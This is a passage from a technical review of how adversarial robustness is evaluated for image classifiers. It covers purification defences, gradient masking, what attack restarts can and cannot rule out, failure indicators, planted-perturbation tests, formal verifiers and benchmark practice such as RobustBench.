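Much of the recent argument concerns purification, in which a diffusion model or similar generator cleans the image through many randomised steps before it reaches the classifier. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reports that DiffPure, an early purification method, was evaluated with approximate gradients because exact ones needed too much memory. Later attacks removed much of the apparent robustness of such defences. MEFA computes the exact gradient with a fixed amount of memory, however many cleaning steps there are, and combines it with EoT.

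The review *Auto-ART* (2026) lists faulty gradients through diffusion models as a separate source of masking. It concludes that no single procedure yet covers deterministic defences, random defences and newer kinds of system.

Even authors who know of the problem do not always test with the strongest known attack. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies which found that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion defences, and one which found that PGD with EoT works better. It still evaluates its own purification method with AutoAttack, so that the results are comparable with those for adversarial training. It does use full gradients, which removes one weakness of the test.

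Random outputs also make it unclear what robust accuracy should mean. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a purification defence with only nine diffusion steps and estimated its worst-case accuracy at 14.1% after 100 PGD steps. According to the paper, the defence sometimes misclassifies images it would otherwise get right because its output varies. These errors can distort a worst-case count. If an evaluator counts an image as broken when any of 100 independent passes gives a wrong label, then with an error rate of 1% per pass, 63% of images would count as broken without any attack.

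Two other recent defences rely on randomness without a diffusion model. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses a network whose internal oscillators start in random states. Its main test is the random version of AutoAttack, which contains only gradient attacks, with 20 EoT draws, and it also uses Square Attack as a check. But the networks of Boytsov and colleagues resisted both gradient attacks and Square Attack while having little real robustness. The paper sensibly warns that its results aren't directly comparable with published figures for deterministic models.

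*DIGN* (2026) adds noise and a filter, and reports 75.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a BPDA attack and 75.7% under Square Attack. These figures are close to each other and to its AutoAttack result, which the paper treats as support for the defence. That support is weaker than it looks, because the BPDA attack took 20 steps with no random start and switched the noise off while searching, so it maximised the loss of a somewhat different classifier. Square Attack averaged 20 random predictions for each query, which should help, but random defences can still weaken it. The defence may be as robust as reported, but an attack that averages full gradients over the noise, with many more draws and steps, would test it better.

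#### Defences that held up

Adversarial training has held up best in these tests. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network to 47% and found no sign of obfuscated gradients. The MultiTargeted attack of Gowal and colleagues later lowered that figure by only about three points, compared with falls of 50 points or more for other defences.

Newer adversarially trained networks show similar stability. Pan's weight-resetting method reached 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The suite's two other attacks, one of them gradient-free, didn't fool the network on any image that its APGD attacks had missed. A separate strong attack gave 50.44%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that its adversarially trained network loses accuracy steadily as attacks get more steps or a larger budget, as we should expect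 if gradients remain useful. But checks of this kind can't rule out obfuscation, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

These defences also tend to have smooth losses. Eustratiadis and colleagues plotted the loss for nine of the highest-scoring CIFAR-10 defences on RobustBench, a public ranking, and found none of the ruggedness they had seen in the other six. The plots are consistent with the earlier measurements of gradient alignment in adversarially trained networks.

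## When can agreement between attack runs be trusted?

Agreement among many restarts shows that this attack rarely does better from a random starting point. A better perturbation may still exist where random starts rarely lead or where the gradient never points. A different attack can find some of the perturbations that this one misses. The most informative tests use networks for which the evaluator already knows that an adversarial perturbation exists or can compute the best one exactly.

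### What restarts can rule out

Suppose that a better maximum attracts a share p of random starts. One restart misses it with probability 1 − p, so N independent restarts find it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each restart has probability p = 0.01 of reaching a particular maximum, N = 100 independent restarts have a 63% chance of finding it at least once and a 37% chance of missing it.

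The same formula gives an upper limit on p when all N restarts find nothing better. With 95% confidence, we can rule out any p that would give N failures in a row less than 5% of the time. For large N, this leaves only values below about 3/N. The limit is still 45% after five failed restarts, and it falls to 14% after 20 and 3% after 100. The 100,000 starts of Mądry and colleagues lower it to 0.003%, but only for the few images they tested.

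In high dimension, p can be far smaller than that. Suppose a run reaches the better maximum only if 30 particular colour channels start on the correct side of their clean values. The probability of such a start is 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion, although the condition involves only 1% of the entries in a CIFAR-10 image.

The limit also applies only to the attack that produced the runs. If the gradient is zero everywhere, p is zero for every gradient-based attack, however many adversarial perturbations exist.

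Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, found cases where random starts helped little. They used a verifier, a program that can prove whether an adversarial perturbation of a given size exists, to find the shortest perturbations for an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units, and compared these with the perturbations found by the Carlini–Wagner attack. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attack came within about 12% of the shortest length on average in the cases that the verifier solved, but in many cases the shortest perturbation was 30% or 40% shorter than the attack's.

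Taking random steps before following the gradient did not help much, but taking a small step towards the best perturbation did, because the attack then found it. In the worst cases, the gradient at first led away from the best perturbation for most target classes. An attack that did badly for one target class also tended to do badly for others on the same image, so runs with different targets are not fully independent evidence.

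### Tests that change the attack

Varying the step size and the number of steps reveals runs that stop too early. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, trained one CIFAR-10 network with unusually strong weight decay and another without regularisation. After five PGD steps, the network with weight decay had 7.11% accuracy and the other had 0.12%. After 100 steps, the network with weight decay had also fallen below 0.1%, so weight decay had only slowed the attack. Varying these settings doesn't reveal any problem that affects every step size equally, such as the vanishing gradients of the neural level sets network.

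Changing the loss function can expose vulnerabilities that repeated runs with the same loss miss. Lee and Chandrakasan found unusable cross-entropy gradients even in networks with no defence. On one ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 4/255, PGD left 6.26% accuracy. When they recomputed the loss for the second most likely class on the images that PGD had failed to break, accuracy fell to 0.10%. They had given the original attack enough random starts to match the total number of runs, so the drop came from the new loss.

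An attack with a new loss can also miss adversarial examples, though. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) ran APGD with the cross-entropy and with the difference of logits ratio (DLR). DLR divides the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong class's score by another gap between scores, so rescaling all the scores doesn't change it. The table gives robust accuracy on 100 images per defence. The last column gives the results after Pintor and colleagues repaired the attack for each defence.

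| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-WTA | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Detector ("Turning a Weakness into a Strength") | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Neither loss is reliably better. Taking the lower of the two results works well for defensive distillation, deep neural rejection and the other detector, but it leaves an error of 12 points for random transformations, 19 for k-WTA and 50 for JPEG compression. Those three defences have random, rough or missing gradients, which changing the loss doesn't fix.

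Gradient-free attacks can find perturbations that gradient-based attacks miss when the gradients are misleading. RobustBench marks an evaluation as potentially flawed if Square Attack achieves a lower robust accuracy than the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack. Pintor and colleagues point out that this check can miss flawed evaluations, because searching without gradients is harder and takes more computation. Randomness can also cause both kinds of attack to fail, as it did in the ensembles of Boytsov and colleagues.

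Another test is to raise the budget until the attack has to succeed. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image into the same uniform grey square. A deterministic classifier gives all these squares the same label, so on ten equally common classes its accuracy can't exceed 10% under the best attack. If accuracy under PGD is higher than that, PGD is failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

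Success at a large perturbation budget is weak evidence that an attack works at a small one. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) is the corrected version of the evaluation with the programming error. It notes that attacks with no limit on the perturbation could produce recognisable pictures of the target class, which suggested that the defence's gradients were useful. Within a budget of 8/255, however, the gradients were bad enough to misdirect AutoAttack.

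An attack's failure at a large budget is also hard to interpret. Pintor and colleagues removed the budget when attacking six image classifiers with published robustness claims, and APGD still failed on at least two of ten images for each. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. The warning is reasonable, but an attack that gets stuck far from the clean image may still work well within a budget of 8/255, and the test doesn't estimate how much lower the true accuracy is.

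Athalye and colleagues include both kinds of failure in a list of five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to gradients do better than attacks with it.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget don't always succeed.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial perturbations that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A much larger budget doesn't make attacks more successful.

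In each case, the evaluator knows which result should be higher and checks whether it is. A defence that weakens every attack by a similar amount keeps the results in the expected order, so it shows none of these signs. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the list may be incomplete.

### Has the attack finished?

Runs can have similar losses without having converged. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measure convergence at the end point of a run with the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). If δ is the perturbation and g is the gradient of the loss at x + δ, then under an ℓ∞ budget

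c = ε‖g‖₁ − δᵀg

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g, and c is how much further the attack could raise the loss if the loss were linear from that point on. For example, if two channels have gradients of 3 and −1 and δ = (ε, 0), then c = 4ε − 3ε = ε. This remaining rise comes entirely from the second channel, which could still move down by ε, because the first is already at its best edge.

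Wang and colleagues tracked the convergence measure c during PGD runs on 20 CIFAR-10 images. It fell steadily towards zero for every image, while the losses levelled off at very different values. They also trained several networks against 20-step PGD, each with a different step size. The final losses of the training attacks had almost the same distribution for every network, but the distribution of c differed, and the networks whose attacks had lower values of c were more robust. So attacks can have closely matching loss distributions and still differ in how well they converged.

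An attack can reach c = 0 without finding the highest loss within the budget. On the one-pixel loss δ² + δ/2 with a budget of 1, a run that ends at δ = −1 has a gradient of −1.5 there, so c = 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, but the loss at δ = 1 is three times as high. The measure is also zero wherever the gradient vanishes, so a saturated classifier would get the best possible value.

A high value of c after many steps can be a sign that the gradient of the loss landscape changed direction between steps. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) proves that, for an image with one pixel, the gradient must have changed direction if the steps add up to more than the budget and c is still above zero.

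Pintor and colleagues automate several such checks. Their six indicators each look for one known problem:

| Indicator | When it triggers |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is exactly zero, or computing it causes an error |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 |
| Silent success | The run passes through an adversarial perturbation but returns a point that isn't adversarial |
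| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss |
| Transfer failure | The perturbation fools a simplified copy of the defence but not the defence itself |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even without a budget |

Silent success is a bug in the attack's code that makes it return the last point of a run instead of the best one. Restarts can't reveal it because every run has the same bug. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD implementations of four widely used libraries. It affected 23% of the images in the original evaluation of k-WTA.

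None of the indicators triggered for plain PGD on an undefended network (0% robust accuracy) or an adversarially trained one (48%). But Pintor and colleagues stress that passing these checks doesn't rule out a stronger attack, just as passing software tests doesn't prove that a program has no bugs.

### Planting a perturbation for the attack to find

The checks so far look for symptoms of a weak attack. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack directly, on a modified classifier that certainly has an adversarial perturbation. For each test image:

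1. Draw random points well inside the allowed set around the image, and at least one point on its boundary.
2. Run all of these points through the defended network up to its last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one that has two classes, and train it to separate the inner points from the boundary points.
4. If the new layer separates them perfectly, run the original attack from the clean image. Otherwise, skip the image.

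The clean image is in the inner class, so every boundary point is an adversarial example within the perturbation budget. The attack's score is the share of images for which it finds such an example, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also run a random search that tries about as many points as the attack queries. If random search does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative.

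Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven failed. One attack, whose code let the network's normalisation statistics change while it ran, scored 0.04 on the test. After the researchers fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test missed this error because the modified classifier labels every clean image correctly. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

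A failing score shows that the attack is an unreliable measure of the defence's robustness, but it doesn't prove that the defence is weak. Four of the stronger attacks that later broke these defences also failed the test. They had found enough perturbations to refute the original claims, but a better attack might have found more.

Zhang and colleagues applied the test to "Ensemble everything everywhere", and the original evaluation code found a planted perturbation only 60% of the time. This alone showed that the defence's AutoAttack figures were unreliable, before anyone had designed a special attack. Part of the remedy was simply to run a standard PGD attack with 500 steps, which left 54.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 61.8% under AutoAttack, even without averaging over the defence's randomness.

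### Comparing attacks with the exact answer

For small networks, a verifier can compute the true robust accuracy. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off. It assigns a yes-or-no variable to each unit that might switch. A solver then searches the combinations until it finds an adversarial perturbation or proves there is none.

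The table shows their error rates converted into robust accuracy. Each network had special training that makes robustness easier to prove, and the four MNIST networks have the same architecture. The CIFAR-10 results are ranges because the solver couldn't settle some images within 20 minutes.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.9% | 95.6% |
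| MNIST, 0.2 | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 60.8% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 51.8% | 49.8–50.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 23.5% | 22.4–22.7% |

PGD's estimate was within about two points of the true value on CIFAR-10 but almost ten points off on MNIST at the largest budget. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD mostly missed images whose smallest adversarial perturbation was nearly as large as the budget allowed. For these images, only a small part of the box contains successful perturbations, so fewer random starts are likely to lead to one. They point out that someone could exploit this by training a network so that its adversarial perturbations lie near the edge of the budget, which would make it look robust when tested with PGD even though it isn't.

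*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) compared a pool of seven attacks with the same verifier on about 2,250 images from each dataset. The shortest successful perturbation that any attack found for an image was, on average, 4.09% longer than the true shortest one on MNIST and 2.21% longer on CIFAR-10. A faster version of the pool did about equally well, at 4.65% and 2.04%.

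These errors are small, but they exclude the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases in which the solver failed to find the exact optimum. Attacks may do worse on those cases. The networks were also weak by modern standards, with clean accuracy between 32% and 56% on CIFAR-10.

An error of a few percent in perturbation length can still cause a large error in robust accuracy. If an attack overestimates the shortest length by 4%, it misses the images whose true shortest perturbation is between 96% and 100% of the budget. There may be very few such images, or many if training has pushed the shortest perturbations close to the budget.

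An attack's comparisons between networks may be more reliable than its absolute figures. Carlini and colleagues used their verifier to measure how much adversarial training helped a small MNIST network. In the 35 cases that the verifier solved for the network both with and without this training, the average shortest perturbation grew from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack's estimates grew from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. Evaluators can test other defences the same way on a network small enough to verify, but a defence that works there may still fail on a large one.

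#### Bounds from the other side

Exact verification takes too long for most large networks, but some programs can prove robustness for part of a test set. The proven share, called the certified accuracy, is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and the accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If the accuracy under attack is 52% and the certified accuracy is 49%, no better attack can lower the accuracy by more than three percentage points, however rough the loss is.

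The gap between the bounds is often much wider. For one MNIST network at a budget of 0.1, PGD left 88.5% accuracy. Tjeng and colleagues found more perturbations, which lowered the upper bound to 85.6%, but they could certify only 69.2%. Of the 10,000 images, a different verifier proved robustness for 372 that theirs had left undecided, so combining the two would raise the lower bound by almost four points. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) warns against relying on a single incomplete verifier, because a network trained to suit one method can have a lower certified accuracy under another.

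Verifiers can also be wrong. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trains small networks to have known adversarial perturbations that PGD and AutoAttack fail to find, and it exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the competition's version of the benchmark, in which every problem has such a perturbation, so a claimed proof of robustness probably means that the verifier has a bug. These networks are also direct evidence that strong attacks can all fail on a small, fully differentiable or piecewise-linear classifier that isn't robust.

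Even a correct proof may not apply to the network in use. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes a sabotaged MNIST network that has 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit. The verifiers tested in the paper did not account for all such differences between computing environments.

### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still a common default. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist for evaluators that includes using adaptive attacks, trying several different kinds of attack and verifying that the attacks have converged, then runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images. AutoAttack helps with variety and convergence, but it can't meet the requirement for adaptive attacks because it runs the same attacks on every defence.

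Some evaluations use less than the full suite. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out one of the four attacks, uses 40 steps instead of 100 and tests 2,500 images, a quarter of the full set. It reports accuracy about 0.5% higher than RobustBench does for the same models. The reduced evaluation is acceptable for comparing models under identical settings, but a small lead over a leaderboard entry would be weak evidence that a model is more robust. At an accuracy near 60%, the choice of images alone gives a standard error of about one percentage point.

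RobustBench has results for more than 120 models and aims to list the best known robust accuracy for each, meaning the lowest that any valid attack has achieved. It excludes classifiers with randomness or an internal optimisation loop, since those features often only obfuscate gradients. It treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary and invites adaptive evaluations from outside, especially when AutoAttack warns that its result may be too high. The leaderboard's figures are therefore more trustworthy than the same AutoAttack score for a defence that the rules exclude.

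*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) recommends choosing attacks with AttackBench, a benchmark that evaluates the attacks themselves. It can identify a weak attack or a faulty implementation, but it can't detect a perturbation that every attack in the benchmark misses. Restarts have the same limitation, though their runs are much less varied.

Because of a bug in the first evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere", Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images to disk and use a separate program to check them against the original images and the original defence. This would catch a perturbation that exceeds the budget, whatever error in the attack caused it.

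### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a defence puts a small learned filter in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The evaluator attacks 1,000 test images with a perturbation limit of 8/255, using 100 PGD steps of 2/255. A typical run leaves 62.0% accuracy. Over 20 restarts, the classifier labels 609 images correctly in every run, so robust accuracy is 60.9%. For a typical image, the final losses differ by 2% between runs. A step size of 1/255 or 4/255 changes the accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The cosine similarity between two runs' perturbations averages 0.1.

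More restarts of this attack would hardly help. If exactly four images were each broken by only one of the 20 runs, each had a one in 20 chance that the last run was the one that broke it, because the order of the runs is arbitrary. The last restart therefore added about 4/20 = 0.2 images on average, or 0.02 percentage points. The evaluator has measured very precisely what PGD can do with this loss. The low cosine is no reason to doubt the figure, since many different directions can raise the loss by similar amounts.

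It is still unclear whether a different attack would do much better. The table gives possible results of further tests.

| Further test | Would raise trust | Would lower trust |
|---|---|---|
| 500 steps instead of 100 | 60.7% accuracy | 48% accuracy |
| A loss that targets each wrong class in turn | 58.5% accuracy | 35% accuracy |
| Square Attack | Breaks 2 images that PGD missed | Breaks 80 images that PGD missed |
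| Budget of 0.5 | 0% accuracy | 25% accuracy |
| Convergence measure c | Near zero, with usable gradients | Near zero because the gradients have vanished |
| Planted perturbations | PGD finds 99%, random search 5% | PGD finds 60% |
| Gradients that skip the filter | 59% accuracy | 12% accuracy |

A drop from 60.9% to 58.5% would not be worrying, because Croce and Hein saw drops of that size on well-behaved networks when they changed the loss. A drop to 35% would mean that the 20 runs had agreed only because the cross-entropy loss limited them all.

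Some of these tests also provide stronger evidence than others. Success at a budget of 0.5 is weak evidence, given what happened with "Ensemble everything everywhere". The planted test is stronger because the evaluator knows the right answer, but a score of 60% would only show that the estimate of 60.9% is unreliable. The attack that skips the filter could provide a better estimate, since the evaluator can check each of its perturbations on the complete classifier.

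Suppose all the results are favourable and the attacks together break all but 580 of the 1,000 images. The evaluator should then report a robust accuracy of 58.0%. If a verifier also certifies 400 images, the true robust accuracy on this test set is between 40.0% and 58.0%. But if skipping the filter leaves 12% of the images unbroken, robust accuracy is at most 12%, however closely the first 20 runs agreed.
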